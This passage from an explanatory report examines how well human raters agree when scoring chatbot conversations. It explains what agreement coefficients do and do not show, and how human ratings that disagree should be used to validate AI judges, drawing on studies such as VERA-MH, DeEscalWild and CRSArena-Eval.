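| Awe (with Budapest) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment (with Kuala Lumpur) | 0.45 | 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

People in Mexico City and Budapest agreed about sadness almost as well across the two cities as within them. For contentment, raters agreed reasonably well within each city but not at all across the two. Agreement on contentment was moderate in Mexico City and substantial in Kuala Lumpur by Landis and Koch's labels, so a team working in only one of them would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

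The result for awe is harder to use. Individual ratings were very unreliable, yet the normalized value suggests that the two cities' averages would be fairly similar with enough raters. That value is also unstable because calculating it involves dividing by two small kappas. Wong and colleagues leave the large-sample behavior of their measures to future work and suggest using a bootstrap in the meantime.

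Instead of repeating the whole study, a chatbot team can follow Wong and colleagues' recommendation to have trusted people, such as medical experts, rate a random subset of the items, with at least two ratings per item. If the ordinary raters agree with each other much less than the experts do, the instructions may be unclear or the raters may be more varied. If they agree much more, they may be copying from each other or following guidelines that oversimplify the task. This comparison is more informative than a verbal label because it uses the same replies and the same scale. The team still has to decide whether the experts' level of agreement is good enough, since experts can also disagree a great deal.

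## How well do people agree when they rate conversations, and what does low agreement mean?

Recent studies of rated conversations report coefficients from about 0.2 to above 0.8. Much of that range comes from what the raters judged, how varied the conversations were, and which coefficient the researchers chose.

### Three recent evaluations

Joko (2026), in *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access*, built a dataset called CRSArena-Eval from 467 conversations between people and nine chatbots that make recommendations. Three online workers scored each chatbot reply for relevance and interestingness, then scored the whole conversation for five other qualities, such as how well the chatbot understood the user. Krippendorff's alpha averages 0.436 over the seven qualities.

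The workers had to pass a quiz on the definitions, and Joko excluded anyone who matched the experts on fewer than 30% of hidden test questions. This is a low bar, because someone who chose every score at random would match about 31% of the time if the test questions used the same mix of scales as the study. Joko also reports that at least two of the first three workers gave the same score on 92% of items, but on such short scales, this would happen on about 73% of items if all three chose at random.

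An earlier dataset, AB-ReDial, covers the same seven qualities. Joko reports a mean alpha of 0.327 for it, although the separate values average 0.313, and concludes that the new ratings are of higher quality. That may be true, but the AB-ReDial conversations took place between two people, while the new ones come from nine chatbots of deliberately mixed quality. That mix would raise alpha even if the ratings were no better.

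*DeEscalWild* (Hasan, Charu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement. Two experts, a police trainer and a specialist in crisis intervention, judged language models that play civilians in police training exercises. They practiced together on four scenarios, then rated the realism of five models in 12 others, scoring many criteria from 1 to 5. Quadratic kappa averages 0.73 and ranges from 0.58 for how the civilian's emotions develop over the conversation to 0.84 for staying in role.

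As in the study of postpartum advice, much of this agreement comes from the mix of systems. Two small models in their original form averaged 2.29 and 2.11. The versions trained on real police encounters, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged between 3.66 and 4.28. Suppose the experts agreed only on each model's average, and their scores for conversations with the same model were unrelated. If those scores typically varied by half to three-quarters of a point, kappa would still be between 0.58 and 0.76. So the experts may have reached 0.73 mostly by telling the models apart.

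In the third study, *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), professional writers wrote conversations for a dataset called UPHELD, and language models proposed the next turn at each point. Five raters scored how similar each proposal was to the writer's turn in content and style, and judged whether the proposal was a reasonable way to continue. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.33, and all five raters gave the same score for about 25% of items.

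That 25% is hard to interpret because unanimity depends heavily on the question. If people answer yes to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time, five raters answering independently will be unanimous on about a third of items. On a five-point scale, they would hardly ever be unanimous. Agreement in UPHELD was highest on two kinds of control item, paraphrases of the writer's own turn and turns chosen at random. These items probably raised the average kappa.

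It would be a mistake to rank the three studies by their coefficients. The last column of this table gives the value that raters A and B from the running example would get on each study's coefficient:

| | Raters per item | Coefficient | Result | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRSArena-Eval | 3 | Alpha, probably interval | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| DeEscalWild | 2 | Quadratic kappa | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| UPHELD | 5 | Cohen's kappa, apparently unweighted | 0.33 | 0.52 |

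A and B's ratings are the same in every row, so a gap of 0.20 can come from the coefficient alone.

### Which qualities people agree on

Comparisons within a study are safer, because the raters and most of the conversations stay the same. These are the alphas for CRSArena-Eval and AB-ReDial:

| Quality | Scale | CRSArena-Eval | AB-ReDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a reply | 0–3 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
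| Overall impression | 0–4 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Understanding the user | 0–2 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Making suggestions the user accepts | 0–2 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Interestingness of a reply | 0–2 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Suggesting something suitable early on | 0–1 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Trying to interest the user in something new | 0–2 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

In both datasets, people agreed most about relevance. They agreed more about their overall impression of a conversation than about whether a single reply was interesting, so a single reply isn't always easier to rate than a whole conversation.

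In DeEscalWild, the experts agreed most on questions they could settle by pointing to words in the transcript. Kappa was 0.84 for staying in role, 0.82 for natural spoken language and 0.81 for avoiding invented details. It was lower on questions where they had to imagine what was going on in the civilian's mind, at 0.65 for believable motives, 0.63 for behavior that reflects trauma and 0.58 for the emotional course of the scene.

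More varied items can't explain this pattern. The variance between the five models' published averages was lowest for invented details (0.48) and twice as high for believable motives (0.97). If variety were the main reason, the experts should have agreed more about motives.

Hasan and colleagues attribute the 0.58 to the need to take in the whole conversation, which averages about 190 turns. This is probably only part of the reason, since the experts also had to read everything to judge whether a model stayed in role. It is probably also harder to judge whether someone calmed down at a believable pace because no single line can show it, whereas a line such as "I understand your concern" is enough to show that a civilian has started talking like an assistant.

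Some questions sound factual but require judgment. Raters were asked whether a chatbot suggested something suitable within the first three exchanges, and alpha was only 0.29 even though the answer is yes or no. Raters had to guess the tastes of a user they had never met. A yes-or-no scale also leaves no room for near misses, which raise alpha on the longer scales.

Empathy is difficult for a similar reason. The clinicians who scored replies about diabetic kidney disease agreed less on empathy than on accuracy. But the orthodontists who scored dental advice agreed less on accuracy, because nearly all the replies were accurate.

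### How the response format changes agreement

*Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019) compared four ways of asking raters the same questions. Language models wrote replies to 50 Reddit conversations. For each question format, a separate group of 40 online workers judged how readable and coherent the replies were.

One group used an ordinary scale from 1 to 6. Two groups gave each reply a number from 0 to 999 relative to a reference reply written by a person. In one of these groups the reference always had a value of 100, and in the other a formula set its value. The last group ranked the replies from best to worst. The table gives the intraclass correlations (ICCs) and, in the last row, the correlation between the two qualities:

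| | 1 to 6 | Reference at 100 | Reference by formula | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability, absolute agreement | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Readability, consistency | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Coherence, absolute agreement | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Coherence, consistency | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Readability with coherence | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Santhanam and Shaikh conclude that the ordinary scale gives the lowest agreement and consistency. This is true for absolute agreement, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Ranking removes differences in leniency because every rater assigns the same set of ranks. Santhanam and Shaikh also normalized the scores from the two reference formats, which probably removed those differences too. On consistency, which ignores leniency, the ordinary scale does as well as ranking for readability and slightly better for coherence.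 Only the format with the reference fixed at 100 is clearly more consistent than the ordinary scale.

Ratings of readability and coherence were almost uncorrelated on the ordinary scale, but correlated at nearly 0.8 when raters had a reference reply. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect that the reference value acted as an anchor, so people may have scored closeness to one number instead of judging two separate qualities. If so, the reference reply increased agreement but made the ratings less informative.

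The ICCs also seem much higher than they would be for one person's ratings. They tend to be higher for all 40 people than for smaller groups of the same people, which is what happens when an ICC describes the group's average score. If these ICCs do describe the average, the Spearman-Brown formula gives one person's readability score a reliability of about 0.03 on the ordinary scale and 0.32 with the reference at 100.

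The study also found that people who had never rated chatbots before agreed better than people who had, but the inexperienced group was larger for every format, which affects the comparison. For ranking, 27 inexperienced people had an ICC of 0.70 for readability and 13 experienced people had 0.55, but both figures imply a single-rater reliability of about 0.08. With the reference at 100, inexperienced people still agreed better, although only seven experienced people used that format.

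Some rating formats also require distinctions that people don't make. In paid pilot studies for UPHELD, raters found a five-level scale for similarity in style confusing, so Subasic and colleagues reduced it to three levels. The researchers also asked which of two replies was more reasonable. Raters could tell whether a reply made sense but struggled to rank two that both did, so the researchers switched to a yes-or-no question. That question seems sensible for spotting bad replies but is less useful for comparing good chatbots, since nearly every model gets a high score.

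Picking a single favorite is a simple task for raters, but kappa still depends on how chance agreement is calculated. In the DeEscalWild study, two experts each picked the most lifelike of five models in each of 12 scenarios, and they agreed in 9. The paper reports a kappa of 0.68, which is about what one gets by assuming that each model had a one-in-five chance of being picked. But neither expert picked either of the two weakest models. If chance agreement is calculated from the experts' actual choices, kappa is between 0.61 and 0.63.

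### Can training remove disagreement?

Researchers have traditionally treated low agreement as error. On this view, if two people score the same reply differently, either the instructions are unclear or somebody has misapplied them, so the researchers should improve the guidelines, train the raters and try again. This sometimes works well, as it did for the Korean car assistants.

In *Common Law Annotations*, Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when several research groups follow this advice separately. Six pairs of researchers started from the same one-sentence definitions of how appropriate, informative and humanlike a chatbot's reply is. Each pair rated 50 replies on a five-point scale, discussed their disagreements for up to half an hour, and rated again. The pairs aimed for an average linear kappa of 0.7.

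Only two of the six pairs reached the target of 0.7. These two had to rate the same 50 replies again after each discussion until they met the target, then move on to another 50. The other four got new replies every time. Lee and colleagues conclude that repetition helps people to settle on shared rules. It may also have helped them to remember what they had agreed about particular replies, so reaching 0.7 on replies they had already discussed doesn't show that they would reach it on new ones.

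The pairs also settled on different rules. One pair judged information by how specific a reply was, and another by its length and whether it was correct. Two pairs judged humanlikeness from the reply alone, so a chatbot that repeated the user's words exactly could get a high score. Two other pairs took the conversation into account and gave such replies a low score. Lee and colleagues compare this to common law, where courts in different countries build up different rules from their own precedents.

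They then gave each pair's guidelines to online workers. This table shows the average kappas for the four pairs that always rated new replies:

| | Workers with the same guidelines | Workers with different guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Information | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Humanlikeness | 0.37 | 0.22 |

The guidelines workers had read hardly affected their agreement on appropriateness. On humanlikeness, agreement was only about 60% as high between workers with different guidelines as between workers with the same ones. The individual figures are noisy, though. Two sets of workers agreed better with each other on appropriateness (0.57) than workers within either set did (0.38 and 0.47).

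Every worker had reached a kappa above 0.7 with the researchers on a trial task, but in the main task the workers' agreement with each other ranged from 0.09 to 0.58. Some workers probably passed the trial by luck, so a short qualifying test is no substitute for measuring agreement in the main study.

The experiment gives a strong reason not to treat rising agreement as proof of better ratings. One pair's guidelines produced a kappa of 0.56 for humanlikeness and another pair's produced 0.25, but this doesn't make the first definition the right one. Researchers can raise agreement by adding rules for difficult cases. The UPHELD guidelines, for example, tell raters to give an incoherent reply a 3 out of 5 for similarity of content. Raters who follow this rule will agree perfectly on incoherent replies, but they will score them above a sensible reply with different content.

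Still, the experiment doesn't show that training is useless. "Humanlike" was too vague to measure until somebody decided whether the rest of the conversation counted, and a study that makes and publishes such a decision is useful to readers. Lee and colleagues recommend that researchers record their discussions and publish how they arrived at their rules. Readers can then see which disagreements the researchers cleared up and which they settled by imposing a rule.

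### The case for correlation

Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *Agreement is overrated*, argue that evaluations of computer-generated text often fail the usual tests of agreement for a good reason. They examined 135 papers from specialist conferences and found that only 24 reported agreement. In those papers, Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.62 and Cohen's kappa averaged 0.40, so by Krippendorff's cut-offs researchers should discard most of the data.

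Amidei and colleagues think this would be wrong, because people can hold different and equally valid opinions about whether a text is fluent or useful. Researchers can't realistically expect raters to give identical scores, but they can expect each rater to be consistent. If a strict rater's scores rise and fall with a lenient rater's, both may be applying the same idea of quality. Amidei and colleagues therefore want researchers to report a correlation alongside the agreement coefficient.

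In the clearest case, three experts scored 5,822 image descriptions from 1 to 4. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, but the correlation was 0.98. When the experts disagreed, the second systematically gave higher scores than the first, and the third gave higher scores than the second. In another case study, the correlations helped identify two people who seemed to have misunderstood what "variety" meant.

Their correlation coefficient, Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, exaggerates the contrast. It compares how many pairs of items two raters put in the same order with how many they put in opposite orders, and ignores any pair that either rater scored equally. A and B put 2,306 pairs of replies in the same order and 136 in opposite orders, and gamma ignores the remaining 2,508. Gamma is (2,306 − 136) ÷ (2,306 + 136), or 0.89.

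A and B also have a kappa of 0.52, yet neither is more lenient than the other on average. So a low kappa with a high gamma isn't enough to show that raters differ only in strictness. Kappa ignores the order of the scores and gamma ignores ties, and these differences alone can produce a large gap between the two statistics. Comparing quadratic kappa with the Pearson correlation would be fairer. For A and B both are 0.72, which correctly suggests that their disagreement isn't due to leniency.

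When raters give yes-or-no answers, gamma can be 1 by chance. In one of the case studies, three native English speakers judged whether computer-generated questions were fluent, with only ten questions to rate. Gamma was 1, although kappa was below 0.4. If one rater rejects one question out of ten and another rejects four, including that one, gamma is 1 and kappa is 0.29. But if the second rater picked the four at random, there would still be a 40% chance that they included the first rater's question, making gamma 1.

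The argument also has a gap. Differences of opinion are a good reason not to require identical scores, but correlation allows only for differences in how people use the scale. If one person likes short replies and another likes long ones, their scores will be negatively correlated, even if both opinions are valid. A high correlation therefore supports the claim that raters share a view of quality, but a low one could reflect either a real difference of opinion or carelessness.

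When raters rotate, correlation also loses its main advantage, which is that it ignores differences in strictness. In CRSArena-Eval, the average Pearson correlation is 0.443, barely above the alpha of 0.436, but the 109 workers may still have differed in strictness. If the calculation compared one column of ratings with another, each column mixed ratings from strict and lenient people, and those differences would lower both the correlation and alpha.

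Both figures are worth reporting when the same few people rate everything, because a large gap between the figures can reveal that one rater is much harsher than the others, as it did among the pathologists.

### When disagreement is information

Others go further and treat some disagreement as a finding. If 60% of users find a chatbot's joke harmless and 40% find it offensive, a team that trains its raters until they all say "harmless" won't learn that many users are offended. Amidei (2021), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, argues that developers who level out genuine disagreement about generated text risk ignoring important aspects of language. Raters may also genuinely disagree about empathy, since a reply that comforts one person may strike another as patronizing.

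Subasic and colleagues treat disagreement between human raters as a sign of difficulty, and suggest that researchers could use it when they develop new measures of quality. They found that AI judges matched the raters' most common score more often when more of the raters had chosen it.

But we can't tell from a split vote why people disagreed. The vote on the joke could reflect a difference of opinion, where 60% of people firmly believe it is harmless and 40% firmly believe it is offensive. Or everyone could be unsure, with each person having a 60% chance of saying "harmless". In either case, two different people will give the same answer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), so the vote and every agreement coefficient will look the same.

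Asking the same people again can show whether they hold firm opinions or are unsure. People with firm opinions will repeat their answers, while people who are unsure will match their own earlier answers only 52% of the time, no more often than they match other people's. Amidei and colleagues recommend repeat ratings as a further check and suggest planning them before the study begins. There should be enough time between the two ratings for people to forget their first answers.

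### Unclear instructions or different opinions?

Repeat ratings can't show whether people who consistently disagree have different opinions or understood the question differently. For example, the two pairs who judged humanlikeness from the reply alone would presumably have done so again a month later.

Amidei illustrates the problem with a short biography of the musician Frank Zappa, which says he was born on December 21, 1940 and died on December 4, 1993. Raters have to decide whether the text clearly answers the question "Did Frank Vincent Zappa die when he was 53 years old?" One rater may say yes because the text gives both dates. Another may say no because the reader has to do a subtraction. A third may say no after getting the subtraction wrong, which is easy to do because Zappa died at 52, shortly before his birthday. The last two raters gave the same answer, but the second needs a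 clearer definition of "clearly" and the third made a mistake.

Researchers could find such differences by asking raters for a short reason in a sample of disputed cases, or by looking at which items raters disagree on. If raters disagree about humanlikeness mainly when a chatbot repeats the user's words, the instructions probably didn't cover that case. If they disagree about all kinds of jokes, and the same people are offended each time, they more likely have different opinions. This is more likely still if the answers vary with a known trait of the raters, such as age or country.

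A more direct test is to clarify the instructions, then randomly assign new raters to the old or new version and have them rate replies that nobody has discussed. If raters agree more under the clearer version, that is good evidence that the original wording was the problem. Lee and colleagues used a similar design, giving six sets of guidelines to different workers. Their results suggest that the definition mattered much more for humanlikeness than for appropriateness.

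Disagreement that remains after this test can still come from mistakes rather than differences of opinion. Amidei and colleagues rewrote their guidelines several times, but their seven raters still differed on some ratings. In the later thesis, Amidei lists taste, background knowledge, personal assumptions and attention to detail among the sources of disagreement. If a rater disagrees with the others because they overlooked something, a team that keeps the rating as a minority view is treating a mistake as an opinion.

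Instructions can also be so detailed that they dictate the answer. If researchers tell raters that every joke about religion is offensive, agreement will rise whatever the raters really think, because they are applying the researchers' judgment instead of their own. Telling raters to consider the whole conversation doesn't cause this problem, since it only explains what the study is meant to measure. A team that needs a rule about religious jokes can ask raters separately whether the reply breaks the rule and whether they find it offensive. It should expect high agreement on the first question and report the spread of answers to the second.

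## Can human ratings that disagree be used to check an AI judge?

People are slow and expensive raters, so many researchers leave most of the scoring in chatbot evaluations to an AI judge and use people to check it. They usually have several people rate a sample of items and measure how much those people agree. They then combine the ratings into a reference score for each item, typically the average or the majority vote, and compare the AI judge's scores with it. If the people disagree, the reference score is uncertain, and the judge can differ from it without being wrong.

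### Clinicians and AI judges on suicide risk

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) used clinicians' ratings to check VERA-MH, an automated test of how safely chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. Language models played ten invented users and held 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5.0 and Gemini 3. Six clinicians from one company shared the rating, with a psychologist and two counselors or therapists assigned to each conversation. They judged five aspects of the chatbot's behavior, such as whether it asked about suicidal thoughts when necessary. The possible labels were "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" and "not relevant".

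That makes 450 items to label. All three clinicians agreed on 336 of them, two out of three agreed on 113, and one item got three different labels. Nominal alpha was 0.77, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.82. Bentley and colleagues rightly resampled whole conversations to get the interval. (Nine conversations share each invented user, so even this interval may be too narrow.)

GPT-4o, acting as the AI judge, then labeled the same conversations. Its alpha with the clinicians' consensus, the label that at least two of them chose, was 0.81 (0.75 to 0.87). Three other AI judges scored between 0.77 and 0.82.

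Three of the labels have an order, so the researchers also calculated ordinal alpha, leaving out any item that somebody had labelled "not relevant". This and another check gave values from 0.76 to 0.81 for the clinicians. Ordinal alpha would have been clearly higher if most disagreements had been between adjacent labels, but the most common disagreement, with 63 of the 229 mismatched pairs, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The rating rules make such extreme disagreements likely because the worst thing a clinician finds determines the label. Two clinicians who differ only on whether the chatbot asked clearly enough about suicidal thoughts can choose labels at opposite ends of the scale.

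Alpha was also a poor guide to which AI judge was best at finding harm. The consensus label was "high potential for harm" for 106 items. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha (0.82) but found only 82 of them, while GPT-5.2 had an alpha of 0.78 and found 90.

### Why a consensus is easier to match than a person

An alpha of 0.81 between the judge and the clinicians' consensus, compared with 0.77 between individual clinicians, doesn't show that the judge is better than a clinician. Any clinician's mistakes can lower the 0.77, but fewer of them affect the 0.81 because two clinicians can outvote a third who is wrong.

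Suppose three clinicians each label 90% of replies correctly as safe or unsafe, half the replies are unsafe, and the clinicians' mistakes are independent. Any two of them agree on 82% of the replies, for a kappa of 0.64. Their majority vote is correct 97% of the time. A fourth, equally accurate clinician would agree with that vote on 88% of the replies, for a kappa of 0.76, which is higher only because the majority vote is a more accurate reference than a single clinician.

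The published counts for VERA-MH allow a fairer comparison:

| | Mismatches | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| One clinician with another | 229 of 1,350 | 0.77 |
| Judge with one clinician | 232 of 1,350 | 0.76 |
| Judge with the consensus | about 62 of 450 | 0.81 |
| One clinician with the consensus | 115 of 1,350 | about 0.88 |

The relevant comparison is between the first two rows, which are almost identical. Bentley and colleagues also report an alpha of 0.76 when they treat the judge as a fourth rater. The last row is too favorable to the clinicians because each of them helped form the consensus.

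*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese test of medical chatbots, shows how large that advantage can be. Two physicians judged whether replies met given criteria, and further review settled their disagreements to produce a final reference. Agreement was measured with balanced F1, which averages the agreement on "met" and on "not met". The physicians scored 0.756 against each other, but 0.858 and 0.898 against the final reference. The study compares AI judges with the final reference but uses 0.756 as their benchmark. A judge that scored 0.80 would therefore pass, even though both physicians agreed with the reference more than it did.

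*MP-Bench* (Shih, Kuan and colleagues, 2026) tests how voice assistants behave in group conversations, with GPT-5 as the judge. In one task, an assistant listens to three people argue and then has to decide who is right. Three human raters assessed whether 280 of the responses were appropriate. The paper reports two figures that commonly appear together. Krippendorff's alpha among the raters was 0.745, and Cohen's kappa between the judge and the raters' majority vote was 0.646. Shih and colleagues conclude that the judge is reliable and substantially aligned with people.

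These two figures shouldn't be compared directly, mainly because, again, one compares individuals and the other involves a majority vote. The difference between the alpha and kappa formulas matters little here. If half of the responses were appropriate and all mistakes were independent, a fourth person as good as the other three would have a kappa of about 0.84 with the majority, and the judge would have a kappa of about 0.57 with a single person. The judge therefore probably agreed with people much less than they agreed with each other, and the printed figures understate the gap. The judge may still be good enough to tell very different assistants apart, since the share of responses it judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 91%.

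*RouterWorld* (2026), a study of systems that choose which language model should answer a question, compares an AI judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other. Fleiss' kappa among six experts was 0.84, and the judge's kappa with their majority vote was also 0.84. The paper concludes from this that the judge has human-level reliability. But the experts matched each other on 95% of the answers, while the judge matched the majority on only 92%.

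### Putting the judge in a rater's place

The simplest fair method is to compare the judge with individual people. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), two people and an AI judge decided whether each of 90 chatbot responses broke a particular rule. Kappa was 0.71 between the judge and one person, and 0.76 between the two people. With only 90 responses, the difference of 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

Another option is to leave out one rater at a time, and compare both that rater and the judge with everyone else. Neither then has a hand in the reference. For VERA-MH, we can estimate the results from the published figures, because the psychologist was the odd one out in only 7 of the 113 two-to-one splits:

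| Person left out | That person's mismatches with the other two | Judge's mismatches with the same two |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologist | 14% | about 19% |
| A counselor or therapist | 19% | about 17% |

The judge could apparently replace a counselor or therapist without lowering agreement, but it agreed less with the other raters than the psychologist did. The overall alphas don't show this difference.

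Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the leave-one-out idea into a statistical test. Suppose raters B and C call a reply safe, while rater A calls it unsafe. If the judge calls it safe, it wins that reply against A because it agrees with the other two. The researchers count the judge's wins and losses against each rater, and test whether the judge falls behind by less than a chosen margin. The judge passes if it does so against at least half of the raters. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 items.

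The margin makes the test easier to pass than its name suggests, because a judge can pass even if the experts agree somewhat more with one another than the judge agrees with them. The margin is 10 percentage points for online workers and 20 for experts, because experts cost more to hire.

In their experiments with models from around 2024, GPT-4o passed the test on a dataset of emotional support for queer youth but failed on MT-Bench, where experts chose the better of two chatbot conversations. GPT-4o matched the majority more often on MT-Bench (68%) than on the emotional-support data (63%), so agreement with the majority wasn't enough to predict the result. MT-Bench had far fewer items per expert (82 compared with 640), which makes it harder for any judge to pass.

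*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) also scores each of three physicians against a reference based on the other two, with a fourth physician to settle disagreements. But it counts the AI judge as acceptable if the judge's confidence interval includes the physicians' average score. Smaller studies have wider intervals, so a team could make a mediocre judge acceptable by testing it on fewer replies.

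People don't always do better than an AI judge in a fairer comparison. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments, and alpha was only 0.118. The judge matched the majority 72% of the time, while two people matched each other 56% of the time. Comparing the judge with the majority but people with each other favors the judge, but it also did at least as well as the left-out person in 84% of the leave-one-out comparisons. The judge may be able to predict other people's choices better than one person can just by averaging out individual tastes.

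### Does the judge differ where people differ?

Two AI judges with the same overall agreement with human raters can make very different mistakes. A judge's disagreement with a two-to-one vote is less worrying than its disagreement with a unanimous label. The VERA-MH counts imply that more than half of GPT-4o's mismatches with the consensus were on the quarter of items on which the clinicians had disagreed.

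Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found a similar pattern in political texts. They labeled 100 texts from each of 14 published studies and had 13 language models do the same. The models disagreed more with people and with each other on the texts the three researchers disagreed on. Clearer instructions improved agreement among people and between people and models. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't automatically assume a model is wrong when it disagrees with a human label. That is reasonable for ambiguous texts, but models can also share a bias that people don't have.

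It helps to check the judge separately on the items where people agree. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) did this in a study of how chatbots respond when users challenge their claims. For one question with four possible labels, kappa was 0.52 between the judge and a person and 0.54 between two people. The paper takes these values as a sign that the distinction itself is difficult. But when both people chose the same label, the judge matched it only 45% of the time, so human disagreement can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers merged the four labels into two, the match rate rose to 85%. The judge was probably usable with two labels but not with four.

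### How high can a judge's correlation be?

For numerical scores, the reliability of the human ratings limits how well even a perfect judge can correlate with them. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derives this limit for software that grades essays. Uto treats each human score, or average of several scores, as a true score plus random error. A perfect judge gives every item its true score. The errors are unrelated to the true scores, so the covariance between the judge's scores and the human scores is simply the variance of the true scores. Dividing this by the two standard deviations gives the square root of the true scores' share of the variance in the human scores, which is their reliability:

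maximum correlation = √reliability

If the human scores have a reliability of 0.64, their maximum correlation with an AI judge's scores is 0.80. The reliability has to be that of the scores used as the reference, so if the reference is an average of several ratings, it is the reliability of that average.

Agreement between two people is not a ceiling, although many papers use it as one. Suppose two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.47, which gives their average a reliability of 0.64:

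| Comparison | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| One rater with the other | 0.47 |
| A third, equally reliable rater with the average of the two | 0.55 |
| A perfect judge with the average of the two | 0.80 |

A judge with a correlation of 0.55 is as good as one more person, and a judge with 0.70 is better than that but still imperfect. Uto calls the second row the human-like ceiling and calculates it as the square root of the product of single-rater reliability and the reliability of the average. The same limits apply approximately to quadratic kappa if the judge's scores have the same average and spread as the human scores. For one set of essays by English learners, Uto's three values for quadratic kappa average 0.50, 0.58 and 0.82.

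When there are many raters, two of them can agree with each other much less than one rater agrees with the group average. In Uehara (2026), *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, about 80 people scored recordings of English learners. Fluency scores from two raters had an average correlation of 0.39, while a typical rater's correlation with the average of all 80 was 0.62. Uehara's system, which combines speech timing with a language model's judgment, reached 0.82. The title calls the 0.62 a ceiling, but about 15 of the 80 raters agreed with the average better than the system did.

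The limit changes how readers should interpret a correlation. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median correlation of 0.69 between AI judges and experts in 13 studies. If the experts' scores had a reliability of 0.64, the judge's estimated correlation with the true scores would be 0.69 ÷ 0.80, or 0.86. With a reliability of 0.95, the estimate would be 0.71.

When reliability is very low, the correction is too uncertain to show whether a judge with a low correlation is good. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), workers' ratings, averaged by occupation, had an estimated reliability of 0.093, which puts the maximum correlation at about 0.30. But the paper's interval for the underlying correlation implies a maximum between 0.14 and 0.40. A judge with a correlation of 0.14 could therefore be perfect or quite poor, and the team would need more human ratings to find out.

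Like the Spearman-Brown formula, this one assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If the judge shares the raters' preference for longer replies, its correlation will be too high as well. Uto warns that when the raters share errors, the real maximum for a judge that gives the true scores can be lower than the formula suggests.

### When more than one rating is reasonable

The idea of a true score makes less sense when people legitimately differ. If 60% of users find a joke harmless and 40% find it offensive, an AI judge that labels it harmless gets full marks for matching the majority, even though its label doesn't reflect the view of the other 40%.

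*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examines a test in which physicians assessed chatbots' medical answers. It argues that if researchers reduce the physicians' labels for each answer to a single correct label, they can't distinguish a judge that is wrong from one that agrees with a minority of physicians. The paper recommends keeping all the labels. A team can then compare, for example, the share of people who call a reply offensive with the judge's probability that it is offensive. Running the judge several times may not produce a useful probability, because its answers may hardly vary. In VERA-MH, GPT-4o's alpha with itself over five runs was 0.98.

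A single person may also find several ratings reasonable, which *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls rating indeterminacy. The paper shows that forcing people to choose one rating can lead a team to pick the wrong AI judge.

Suppose people consider both "safe" and "unsafe" reasonable labels for each of 100 borderline replies. When they have to choose one, they lean toward caution and pick "unsafe" 80% of the time. Judge X also rates both labels as reasonable but picks "safe" 80% of the time. Judge Y rates only "unsafe" as reasonable and always picks it. If X's choice on each reply is independent of people's, X matches a person on 32% of the replies and Y on 80%. The team would choose Y, although X agrees with people about which labels are reasonable and differs only in which one it usually picks.

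Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking each rater for a response set, meaning every rating they consider reasonable. X would then match people on all 100 replies. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine language models, judges selected with the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, they measured performance by checking whether a judge would block the same outputs as people and whether it would estimate the same share of toxic outputs.

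Even with response sets, careless raters can tick too many options or overlook one, and people can disagree about what is reasonable. A team that has to block or release each reply also needs a rule for borderline cases, such as blocking any reply that at least 30% of raters consider possibly unsafe. It should choose that rule before comparing judges, because changing the threshold can change which judge is best.

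## What do published evaluations leave out?

Readers can check an evaluation only if the researchers publish details such as the number of raters or a table of counts, and many publish very little. The largest recent audit of this reporting is *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, the survey mentioned in the first section of papers on long generated texts. It covers 284 papers, 40 of them about dialogue, the most common task.

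### An audit of 284 papers

The researchers started with 9,172 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2023 to 2025. A keyword search and a vote among three language models narrowed these to 1,891 papers in which people appeared to evaluate long generated texts. The researchers selected 356 of the papers from 2024 and 2025 to read in full, and 72 of those did not qualify. A reader answered 37 questions about each of the remaining 284. Twenty of the questions were about whether the paper gave a particular piece of information that others would need to repeat or interpret the evaluation.

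The median paper reported seven of the 20 items, and only five papers reported more than 13. Some items don't apply to every study, but the researchers would expect most studies to report 15 or 16.

| Information | Share of papers that give it |
|---|---|
| Qualities that people rated | 98% |
| Number of items rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Instructions for raters | 52% |
| A value for agreement | 46% |
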